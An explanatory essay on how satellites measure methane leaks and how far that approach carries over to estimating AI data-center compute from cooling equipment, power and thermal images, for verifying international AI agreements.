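# Where the satellite methane analogy fails for remote monitoring of AI compute

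## How methane is measured from orbit, and what an AI training run leaves to see

Methane is the main component of natural gas and a strong greenhouse gas. Over the past decade, satellites have become sensitive enough to find large methane leaks. With the right image, an analyst can locate a leaking well or landfill, estimate how much gas escapes each hour, and often work out which facility is responsible, without needing the operator's consent.

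People concerned about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would like a similar way to monitor it from outside. If states agreed to limit the largest AI projects, each would want to check on the others rather than rely on their self-reports. They would monitor AI compute, which means both the capacity of AI-specialized chips and the calculations those chips perform. A large data center, like a gas field, is an industrial site visible from above. But a methane satellite measures the harmful release itself. For the analogy to hold, outsiders would need to be able to measure something about AI compute just as directly.

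### From sunlight to tonnes per hour

Until recently, most figures for methane emissions came from multiplying the number of cows or barrels of oil by an "emissions factor", the amount of methane that earlier research had found per cow or per barrel. *Remote Sensing of Atmospheric Methane* (Veldman, Escudero and colleagues, 2025), a primer for policymakers from the University of California, Los Angeles, calls these bottom-up estimates useful but often old and unrepresentative. Direct observations have mostly shown them to be too low. One analysis of satellite data put emissions from the Permian Basin, the largest oil-producing region in the United States, at more than double the earlier estimates.

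Nearly all methane satellites record sunlight that has passed down through the air, scattered off the ground and come back up. Methane absorbs some wavelengths of this light strongly and lets neighbouring ones through, because the bonds between its carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms vibrate in fixed ways. Two bands in the shortwave infrared, around 1.65 and 2.3 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), suit satellites best because methane absorbs strongly there relative to other gases. The more methane along the light's path, the darker these bands look. Carbon dioxide absorbs at 1.61 microns, close enough to overlap with the 1.65-micron band, so an instrument with coarse spectral resolution can confuse the two gases.

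The instrument records only the brightness of each pixel at each wavelength. Turning brightness into an emission rate takes two calculations, and each adds error.

The first step is the retrieval, in which an analyst takes a physical model that predicts how bright each wavelength should be for a given mix of gases and runs it backwards, from the observed brightness to the amount of methane in the column of air above each pixel. Many teams use a matched filter, which compares a pixel's spectrum with that of the surrounding scene and scores how closely the difference resembles methane's absorption pattern. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, built to photograph land, record only a few broad bands, so analysts compare the brightness at 1.61 microns with that at 2.19 microns, where methane absorbs more, and then compare the result with images from other days. Either way, the product is a map of excess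 methane. If the leak is big enough, the map shows a plume, a streak that starts at the source and trails downwind.

Adding up the excess over all the pixels in the plume gives a mass in kilograms, which specialists call the integrated mass enhancement, or IME. A mass is not yet a rate, since a small leak in still air can leave as much gas overhead as a big one in a strong wind. The usual conversion is

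Q = U × IME / L

where Q is the emission rate, U the effective wind speed and L the length of the plume. The formula is less mysterious if one notices that L/U is a time, the time that the wind needs to carry gas from one end of the plume to the other. Dividing the mass by that time gives the rate at which the source must be supplying new gas. Take a plume with 500 kg of excess methane, 2,000 m long, in an effective wind of 3 m/s. Gas crosses it in 667 seconds, about eleven minutes. So the source is emitting 500 kg every 667 seconds, which is 0.75 kg a second, or 2.7 tonnes an hour.

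The word "effective" hides a good deal. Weather data usually give the wind at 10 m above the ground, while the plume rises, mixes and spreads through air that moves at other speeds. Some teams therefore convert one into the other with a fitted line. The supplement to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, a study that researchers from Stanford and the University of Michigan ran through 2025, gives the version that several groups use:

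U = 0.34 × U₁₀ + 0.44

with U₁₀ the wind at 10 m and both speeds in metres per second. If the 3 m/s in the example had been the 10 m wind, the effective wind would be 1.46 m/s and the leak would shrink from 2.7 to 1.3 tonnes an hour. Of the fifteen analysis teams in the study, seven made a conversion of this kind, six used the 10 m wind as it stood, and for two the practice is unknown. This does not mean that their estimates differ by a factor of two, because the coefficients belong to a particular way of outlining the plume and measuring its length, and a team that skips the conversion may also define L differently. But any percentage error in the wind passes straight through to the rate, and the wind itself is normally a value from a weather model for a point some way off. When the Stanford and Michigan researchers compared the winds that teams had used with readings at the site, the agreement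 was weak to moderate.

### How small a leak, and under what sky

A detection limit is the smallest source that a method finds reliably under stated conditions. Wind speed matters because the formula can be rearranged as IME = Q × L / U. If the wind doubles, the same leak leaves half as much gas above each stretch of ground. Very calm air is also a problem, because the plume folds over itself and its length is no longer a useful measure. According to Veldman and colleagues, conditions are easiest with steady winds of 2 to 5 m/s, a clear sky and a bright, uniform surface.

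Instruments fall into two broad types. Wide-area mappers cover a region or the whole planet with pixels kilometres across and are good at measuring totals for a basin or a country. Point-source imagers have pixels of 60 m or less and can single out a facility. The table gives the UCLA primer's approximate limits for point sources.

| Instruments | Coverage | Pixel size | Smallest point source in one pass |
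|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | Global, daily | 5.5 × 7 km | 10 to 25 tonnes an hour |
| Sentinel-2, Landsat 8 | Global, every 2.5 to 16 days | 20 to 30 m | 1 to 10 tonnes an hour |
| EMIT, PRISMA, EnMAP | Selected regions or scenes | 30 to 60 m | About 500 kg an hour |
| GHGSat, Tanager-1, WorldView-3 | Selected scenes | 3.7 to 30 m | About 100 kg an hour |

The detection limit for TROPOMI, a European instrument, is shown as a range because the primer gives 25 tonnes an hour in one place and 10 in another. At the higher limit, TROPOMI would have detected the 2015 blowout at the Aliso Canyon gas store in California, which peaked at about 50 tonnes an hour, but no landfills, since the largest emit about 20. The best imagers can detect emissions of roughly 100 kg an hour, the threshold for a super-emitter under US rules. Aircraft can detect about 10 kg an hour, but they have to be flown to the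 site.

The 100 kg figure is probably optimistic for everyday use. The Stanford and Michigan group downloaded the records of all 762 public plumes that Tanager-1, a satellite flown for the non-profit Carbon Mapper, had detected over the Permian by February 2026. Small leaks should outnumber large ones there, at least down to 100 kg an hour, but the count drops off somewhere below 200 to 400 kg an hour. This suggests that the satellite detects only some of the sources in that range.

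Veldman and colleagues expect a 100 kg detection limit to capture between 75 and 99 percent of the world's point-source emissions. Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues (2024), in *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*, give lower figures for oil and gas well sites in the New Mexico part of the Permian. A fleet that caught every leak above 1 tonne an hour would find 20 percent of emissions there, and one that caught every leak above 200 kg an hour would find 62 percent. They treat these figures as upper bounds because no fleet watches everything all the time, and they expect much lower shares in basins with fewer big leaks. The two sets of figures are shares of different totals, so they don't strictly conflict, but the Permian figures seem the better guide to what a regulator in an oil region would miss.

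The instruments need sunlight, so they cannot measure methane at night or during the polar winter. Cloud also blocks their view. Snow and ice are too bright for them, and open water is too dark unless the satellite can angle itself to catch the glint. A Franco-German satellite called MERLIN, due for launch around 2027 or 2028, will carry its own laser and should be able to work at night, but it is the only planned mission of its kind.

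Intermittent leaks are a subtler problem. Most methane satellites pass over a given place at the same local time and return after anything from a day to a week, so they have a good chance of missing a release that lasts an hour. When a satellite does catch one, the reading may be a poor guide to emissions over the rest of the month. The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) notifies governments and companies of large plumes. *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, based on the replies so far, most of the detected plumes came from short operational events for which the operator had permission.

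### Testing the satellites against known leaks

Satellite methane estimates are credible because independent researchers have repeatedly tested the analysts by releasing known amounts of gas and asking them to estimate the amounts without being told.

Sherwin and colleagues tested satellite methane measurements in the Arizona desert in October and November 2022. They released compressed natural gas from a stack through precise flow meters, starting at least fifteen minutes before each satellite passed so that a plume had time to form. Releases ranged from about 0.03 to 1.5 tonnes an hour, and on some passes they released nothing. Six teams analyzed images from nine satellite systems. The teams knew the coordinates of the stack and the rough maximum rate, but not whether gas was flowing on a given day. They submitted estimates twice, first using winds from weather models and then using wind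 measured at the site.

Out of 134 results, 46 were correct detections and 34 were correct reports of no methane. The teams missed 41 real releases, 25 of them with Sentinel-2 and Landsat, which are the least sensitive. For the other 13 results, the satellite had not been pointed at the site. No team reported methane that wasn't there. The smallest release any team found was 33 kg an hour, using WorldView-3, a commercial satellite with pixels under 4 m across.

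Estimates of size were rougher. Of the nonzero estimates, 55 percent fell within 50 percent of the true rate, and individual errors ranged from 56 percent too low to 456 percent too high. The errors largely cancelled when averaged over many readings. One team, from the satellite company Maxar, later found that it had misread an outdated table of methane's absorption and that its figures were probably 2.3 times too high. Without Maxar's estimates, 63 percent fall within 50 percent of the true rate. Better wind data considerably improved the overall fit. The teams were also overconfident. Their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true rate 70 percent of the time, and only 52 percent of the time after they received the on-site wind data.

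These results may not hold in the field, because the test site was dry and bare, with little equipment to confuse the picture, and the teams knew exactly where to look. Some of the full images showed false streaks, about as strong as the real plume, over a nearby pond and a highway. An analyst can often recognize such artifacts by laying the methane map over an ordinary photograph, but when the source is unknown this becomes a matter of judgement. Sherwin and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee detecting emissions of 33 kg an hour outside such a test.

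The 2025 study was larger, running all year in four phases with twelve satellite systems and fifteen teams. About a third of the events were blanks, with no gas released. MethaneSAT, an Environmental Defense Fund satellite, failed in June 2025, and its team submitted no results for the twelve releases made for it. Carbon Mapper's team detected all 31 releases that Tanager-1 had imaged under usable conditions and raised no false alarms on five blanks. GHGSat, a Canadian company with its own fleet, detected about 92 percent. It missed more because of cloud than because of limited sensitivity. Although the test site was in a desert, GHGSat lost 42 of its 107 planned observations to cloud.

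With the older multipurpose satellites, results depended as much on the analyst as on the instrument. A group from Nanjing University detected none of 67 releases in Sentinel-2 images and raised no false alarms. The German company Orbio Earth, using images from the same satellites, detected 38 of 50 releases but also reported methane on 23 of 42 passes when there was none. Many of these releases were at or below Sentinel-2's known detection limit, so the misses are unsurprising. The false alarms are a newer finding and came disproportionately from methods that rely on machine learning, which reported methane in 58 of 302 scenes without any, compared with 13 of 317 for the other methods. The two kinds of method did not differ significantly on the more sensitive satellites.

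Whether a methane release counts as detected can depend on the threshold for reporting it. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning on hyperspectral radiance* (2026) describes a machine-learning system for EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. The system identified five of seven controlled releases. A sixth appeared on its methane map, but the estimated probability was too low to count as a plume. Human analysts also have to decide when a signal is strong enough to report. The Dutch space research institute SRON, one of the fifteen teams in the 2025 study, marked the cases in which it could see a faint signal at the stack but would not have reported it in ordinary work.

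To assess the size estimates, the researchers fitted a line through each team's results, where a slope of 1 means that estimates rise in step with the true rate. Carbon Mapper's slope was 0.94 (95 percent interval 0.65 to 1.24) and GHGSat's was 0.83 (0.66 to 1.00). Eight teams working on images from the German satellite EnMAP got slopes from 0.39 to 0.95. So a single satellite estimate of a leak is accurate to perhaps a factor of two, and it depends partly on who did the analysis. But people know roughly how large the error can be, because researchers have checked satellite estimates against a flow meter.

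### What a training run leaves outside the building

On the AI side the quantities have names of their own.

- A training run is the sustained computation that produces or improves an AI model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can usually do both.
- A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training runs are sized in total FLOP, chips in FLOP per second. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.
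- An H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity: the number of H100 chips, a widely used model from the US company Nvidia, that would match a given stock of hardware. One H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.
- IT power is the electric power available to a data center's computing equipment, without cooling and other overheads. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts for the chips alone.

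Suppose that 10,000 H100s work at 40 percent of their peak, which is a plausible assumption. They complete 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same run would take about a week on 40,000 chips and almost four months on 2,500. All three runs would produce the same model and count the same under an agreement that capped the total FLOP in a training run, but the installations would look quite different from outside.

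An outsider can observe the industrial activity around a training run, but not the computation itself, which does not escape into the air as methane does. Wasil and colleagues list the main traces. Commercial satellites with a resolution finer than a metre can show construction, specialized cooling units and equipment deliveries. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which infrared cameras may detect even when the building is concealed. Electricity use may show in grid data, which a state could obtain by espionage or by installing its own meters. Customs records can reveal an unusual flow of chips into a region. A state can also trace payments, and employees may disclose the work.

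Large data centers are easier to watch than methane plumes in one respect. They take a long time to build and then stay in place, so an observer can wait out a cloudy day that would hide a short gas release entirely. The paper also lists ways to hide a data center. A state could put it underground or next to a power plant, release its heat into a large body of water, or use older chips. Methane operators also have some ways to avoid detection, such as waiting until nightfall to vent gas deliberately.

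Wasil and colleagues take their precedents for remote sensing from the nuclear field. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states declare and to plan inspections, and a private group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial images to find new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur test site. For energy monitoring, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its electricity use. In these cases, as with a data center, the observer sees an activity and infers something else from it. A satellite detects methane directly, which makes methane a more hopeful comparison, but also a more doubtful one because monitoring a data center depends on inference.

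Methane measurements are uncertain because of wind, sunlight and the brightness of the ground, over which an operator has little control. The satellite also detects the regulated gas itself. Many plumes in the MARS system turned out to be permitted releases, but they were still methane entering the atmosphere. A data center's cooling units, heat and power draw are only proxies for its computation, which cannot be observed. An observer has to estimate the capacity of the chips from the equipment, with cooling equipment as a rough guide, and then use that capacity to estimate the calculations performed. The second estimate depends on how hard the operator runs the chips and whether it uses them for one large training run, a hundred small ones or inference for paying customers.

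Wasil and colleagues argue that if someone could measure the energy reaching a data center with reasonable accuracy, it should be possible to approximate the number of FLOP completed there, although perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Even an exact total would not show what the FLOP were used for. This kind of estimate is more like the old methane inventories than the satellite measurements that corrected them, because it multiplies something countable by a factor. The inventories were mostly too low, and researchers discovered this by measuring the gas.

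## Estimating a data center's computing capacity from its cooling equipment

The most developed public attempt to estimate a data center's computing capacity from outside comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It publishes figures for the power, computing capacity and cost of 96 AI data centers, which it estimates hold a little under half of the world's AI compute. Epoch counts mostly cooling equipment. A modern AI building gives off so much heat that this equipment usually has to stand outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it.

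### What an analyst looks for

From above, an AI data center is a large, flat-roofed building that looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three kinds of equipment that together distinguish it. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. The third is a nearby substation, which in the United States is a grey slab carrying boxes and cables, and in China often has its own building. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

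The free Sentinel-2 images that methane analysts use also show when a builder clears the land and puts on the roof. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm or less, which cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, because Epoch AI uses a different formula for each type, and then counts the units and the fans on each unit. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines, have many small ones in a grid.

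Local air permit applications can provide a second estimate of a site's power. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a builder in the US normally needs a permit for them, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Builders often size the generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity approximates the site's peak demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup capacity than peak demand.

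### From fans to chips

Epoch AI fitted its cooling model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. An analyst enters the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up, and the model returns the heat that one unit can remove, in megawatts (MW). Two formulas turn this into electric power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

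Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the units also remove from power supplies and lighting, which makes their capacity somewhat larger than the IT power. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI uses peak PUE, which is the ratio of the two capacities rather than of average use. Without better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

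Two more formulas lead from power to computing capacity:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. Their product is about 1.74 for the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia system with 72 chips. The divisor in the last formula is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, about double its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure because it believes most frontier training runs now use that format.

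One example is the first building at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Satellite images show rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Suppose the building has 82 chillers, each can remove 1.5 MW of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. These three numbers are invented, but the chip figures are realistic for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 1,200 watts and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip.

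| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 82 × 1.5 MW | 123 MW |
| IT power | 123 MW / 1.2 | 103 MW |
| Total facility power | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Number of chips | 103 MW / (1,200 W × 1.74) | 49,300 |
| H100-equivalents | 49,300 × 5 × 10¹⁵ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) | 125,000 |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the real building at 103 MW of IT power and 127,000 H100-equivalents. Crusoe has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell chips, so the chip formula is accurate to within 2 percent. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. These figures support the second half of the calculation but provide little evidence about the accuracy of counting fans, because Crusoe had already reported the 103 MW.

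Company power figures also need care. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the program's seven US sites, notes that companies are inconsistent about whether they include cooling. The developer of the site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 gigawatts for the whole facility. Someone who mistook the larger figure for IT power would overestimate the number of chips by more than 40 percent.

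### How close the estimates come

The best-documented check uses a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, which gives a capacity of 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, within 1 percent of the estimate. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity of only one other site, and describes its estimates for both as near-perfect.

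The match at Omaha was for cooling capacity, though, and IT power still has to be inferred from it. Since cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building there at 79 MW and does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for chips that use more power. An analyst with only the photograph and the formula would have put the IT power at more than twice the figure Epoch AI now uses.

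Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the cooling model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that value. Further analysis suggests that 80 percent of Epoch AI's IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Abilene building, that would mean 74 to 144 MW, or roughly 36,000 to 70,000 chips. Because the same cooling unit removes different amounts of heat under different operating conditions, the manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice.

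Combining sources improves the estimate. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power at Abilene, some from company reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. At Colossus, the xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, its estimates range from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists correctly counts this as agreement, but a range that wide would also fit a site 50% larger.

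*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched Epoch AI's database, claimed that Epoch AI could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins." Its record looks better than that of the methane satellites tested in the Arizona desert, but the methane teams made their estimates without knowing the true values. Epoch AI's largest error fell after it tuned its cooling model, partly on the reference data. A model tuned this way will tend to be more accurate on that data than on new buildings. Some of the reference values were themselves estimates, and for many sites the analysts could read permits and company statements before settling on a number.

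The 77 to 118 percent range measures how well the model fits the sites used to improve it. Its accuracy on an undeclared site is still unknown. A fair test would not be hard to design. Operators could submit sealed figures for the IT power and chips in a few dozen buildings, and analysts would estimate them from images alone. The set would also include some warehouses and ordinary data centers, which would serve the same purpose as the blanks in the methane tests. It would be harder to persuade operators to take part.

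### Misread and missing cooling

The largest published error came from misidentifying the type of cooling equipment. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI used its formula for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, but later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The mistake was noticeable because 1.5 gigawatts was far too much for a building of that size. An estimate that was only 50% too high might have gone unnoticed.

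Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs itself. The gap is big because Amazon owns the largest site in the database by IT power, at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects these building designs to become less workable as builders pack more power into each building.

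A change in how chips are cooled could make capacity estimates less reliable even where the fans are clearly visible. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed-loop liquid cooling, in which the water circulates without evaporating. If the chips can tolerate fairly warm water, the operator may not need chillers for much of the year, or at all. It can use dry coolers instead, in which fans blow air across outdoor coils carrying the water. From above, these may look much like a row of chillers. The site would be no easier to hide, because it would still have to release its heat outdoors.

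However, the conversion from fans to megawatts would be less certain. A coil sheds heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the water and the air. On a 35 °C afternoon, water entering at 55 °C loses about twice as much heat through the same coil as water entering at 45 °C. An ordinary photograph does not show the water temperature. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives no separate error range for dry coolers.

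Warmer water also changes the ratio of total power to IT power. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, an industry analysis of cooling systems, attributes 60 to 80 percent of a data center's non-IT electricity to cooling, chiefly the chillers. If running without chillers lowered the peak PUE at Abilene from about 1.4 to 1.2, the same 147 MW would support about 122 MW of computing equipment instead of 103. An analyst who didn't know about the change would then undercount the chips when estimating from the substation or the generators. Operators also generally count the fans inside servers as part of IT power, so that figure includes a little less fan power when the servers are liquid-cooled.

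### Checking what builders announce

Satellite images are more reliable for checking claims about the building itself. The Federation of American Scientists followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed earth inside it, so the announcement was accurate.

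On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end, where the foundations were still unfinished. Work done in the eighteen days between the image and the press release is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. In late May and June, the dark foundation layer was still being covered with what looks like concrete, and the steel was nearing completion only around August, with part of the eastern end still exposed. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

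This is closer to a methane measurement than anything in the cooling model, because the steel is directly visible. The same images could not have shown whether the halls would supply 100 MW.

Cooling equipment can still reveal an exaggeration if it is large enough. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced a gigawatt of capacity at xAI's second Memphis data center when a satellite image published by Epoch AI researchers showed only 350 MW of cooling. Even if the gigawatt covered the whole facility and the peak PUE was 1.4, the computing equipment would have drawn about 700 MW. That is twice what the visible cooling could remove, so the claim could be right only if the model's estimate was too low by a factor of two, the limit of its margin of error. The site has since grown, and Epoch AI now lists it at 946 MW of IT power.

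Forecasts of when a building will open are less reliable than a count of what is already built. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass a gigawatt of total facility power in July 2026. In September, Oracle counted six buildings ready, which at 147 MW each comes to about 880 MW.

### Power, chip type and chip number

In late 2024, before Epoch AI's database existed, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute and its governance, doubted that satellite images were much use for tracking the spread of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists summarizes their argument as being that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract from an image. The Federation replies that analysts can use images to independently verify visible infrastructure and construction progress, and to make broad estimates of capacity. It concedes that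 images cannot show the chips, so the disagreement is narrower than it first sounds. The reply's author is not a disinterested party, having worked on the image analysis for Epoch AI's database.

Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic, at least about estimating power capacity. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, provided that the analyst has recognized the cooling equipment and the method is as accurate on new sites. It does not reveal how much power the site consumes, because a photograph of a fan does not show how heavily the chips are being used.

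Their doubt about chip type has held up better, and Epoch AI's own figures for Omaha show how much estimates of computing capacity depend on it. The table gives the capacity each building adds.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
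| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

All five buildings have the same IT power, but the last would have ten times the computing capacity of the first. The difference comes from the chips that Epoch AI assumes Google will have by then. Capacity nearly triples even between the first building and the third, a bigger gap than the cooling model's worst expected error.

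Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from its records of which company owns which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025 contains Nvidia's B200, and that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. This method is sensible for companies that buy in public and want the newest hardware, but it would work much less well for a government that filled a building with older or smuggled chips. The ownership records also rest partly on Epoch AI's data center estimates, so to avoid circular reasoning it has to use only the part of the records that is independent of those estimates.

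An estimate of the number of chips is subject to both uncertainties, and it also depends on how full the racks are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia where satellite images show that only two of the three zones have enough cooling for AI work. Colored streaks over some of the fans show that they were turning when the satellite passed, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that the building is in operation. But to estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' capacity by a reported occupancy rate for the area's racks, about 76 percent, which can't be determined from images of the roof. An entry from the database, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, also relies on more than images. It bases its claim that 110,000 Nvidia chips are in operation on turbines that looked connected, a lack of construction around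 them, and earlier tweets from Elon Musk.

The best time to see inside a data center may be before the roof goes on. The Federation suggests that images of the bare foundations could show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. An analyst would need a clear image from the few weeks when the foundations are exposed, and would still not know which chips the operator later installed in the racks.

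## Whether heat and electricity use reveal a training run

An analyst can estimate how much computing a data center could do by counting its cooling units, but cannot tell from the count whether it is doing any, how hard the chips are working or what they are working on. Each question needs a different kind of observation, and the questions later in the table are harder to answer without the operator's cooperation.

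| Question | Observation that can answer it | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the site built? | Ordinary satellite photographs | Anyone who can buy images |
| Is it switched on? | Sharp thermal images of the cooling equipment | Anyone who can buy images or fly a drone nearby |
| How hard is it working? | Electricity readings, with heat as a rough guide | The operator, the utility or the grid operator |
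| What is it computing? | Fast power readings, traffic between chips, re-runs of declared jobs | Someone with equipment at the site |

### Seeing whether a site is on

All objects give off infrared light, and warmer ones give off more. A thermal camera records this light, and an analyst can use the recording to calculate a surface's temperature. Clouds block both thermal and methane satellites, but thermal satellites can work at night, unlike nearly all methane satellites. Night is often the better time because the sun is no longer heating the roofs.

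How much detail a thermal image shows depends heavily on the size of its pixels. The thermal camera on Landsat 8, a US government satellite, has pixels about 100 m across. A building 300 m long and 100 m wide fills about three of them, and each mixes heat from machinery with heat from the roof and parking lot. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 m. The same building would fill about 2,400 of those, enough to pick out a row of chillers.

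SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's images can show a data center going live, often days or weeks before any public announcement. It says the images can also show when only one building is drawing power on a campus that its owner calls operational. The published evidence is thin, because the article's only example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where the image shows which parts of the substation and cooling plant are warm. A bitcoin mine turns electricity into heat just as an AI data center does, so a thermal image would not distinguish the two.

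The image may also have been old. Satellite Evolution Group's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image* (December 2025) calls it "near-real-time", but SatVu's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*. SatVu has since released images from a second satellite, HotSat-2. According to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*, they show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia, including a refinery running below capacity.

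SynMax, an energy data company that flies drones with thermal cameras, has published a more useful example. Its *Beyond the Visual* covers a data center campus in Red Oak, Texas, planned as seven 52 MW units. An industry database listed one unit as operational and another as under construction, with a start date of 28 February 2026. Thermal images showed both running, the second on 21 January, more than a month before its listed start date. Two more units were complete but not yet running. An ordinary photograph would have shown four finished buildings, but not that two were idle.

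Red Oak also shows how long a finished building can go before it starts operating. SynMax's platform, which tracks construction by satellite, gave a median estimate of 28 March 2025 for the first unit to come online. The start date in the database was nine months later. Anyone who assumed that operation began when construction ended could have credited the site with most of a year of computing that it never did.

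A drone visit costs only $1,000, but the drone has to fly close to the site. A trader in Texas can easily arrange that, whereas a government trying to watch a rival's data center would need permission it is unlikely to get, so it would have to rely on satellites.

SatVu and SynMax both sell this service, but neither gives an error rate for it, and neither product appears to have had an independent test comparable to the blind methane releases in Arizona. The basic claim is still plausible, since a building that draws 52 MW has to get rid of about 52 MW of heat. But warm chillers don't quite prove that chips are running, because builders often test a new cooling system with electric heaters before the servers arrive.

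### The dispute over data "heat islands"

Independent researchers have looked for the heat of data centers in coarser satellite images, and they disagree about whether it is visible. *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers* (Paddison, 2026), a CNN article, describes a preprint by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues. They compared about 20 years of temperature records with the locations of more than 6,000 data centers outside dense cities. They found that the land surface warmed by 2 °C on average after a data center opened, and by 9 °C in extreme cases, with effects up to 10 km away.

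If that were right, even free, low-resolution images would reveal a working data center. But the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data center industry, points out in a critique that the temperature data had pixels 500 m across. Most of the facilities were also fairly small, at around 10 to 20 MW, and older than the AI boom.

A later study in *Environmental Research Letters* found almost no such effect. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarizes its results for 12 data centers near Tokyo, which are based on 13 years of thermal images. The surface at the building sites became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day, because modern roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when server heat should be easiest to see, the change was negligible. The study did find nighttime warming in drier and more continental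 climates, but it began during construction, before anyone had installed servers.

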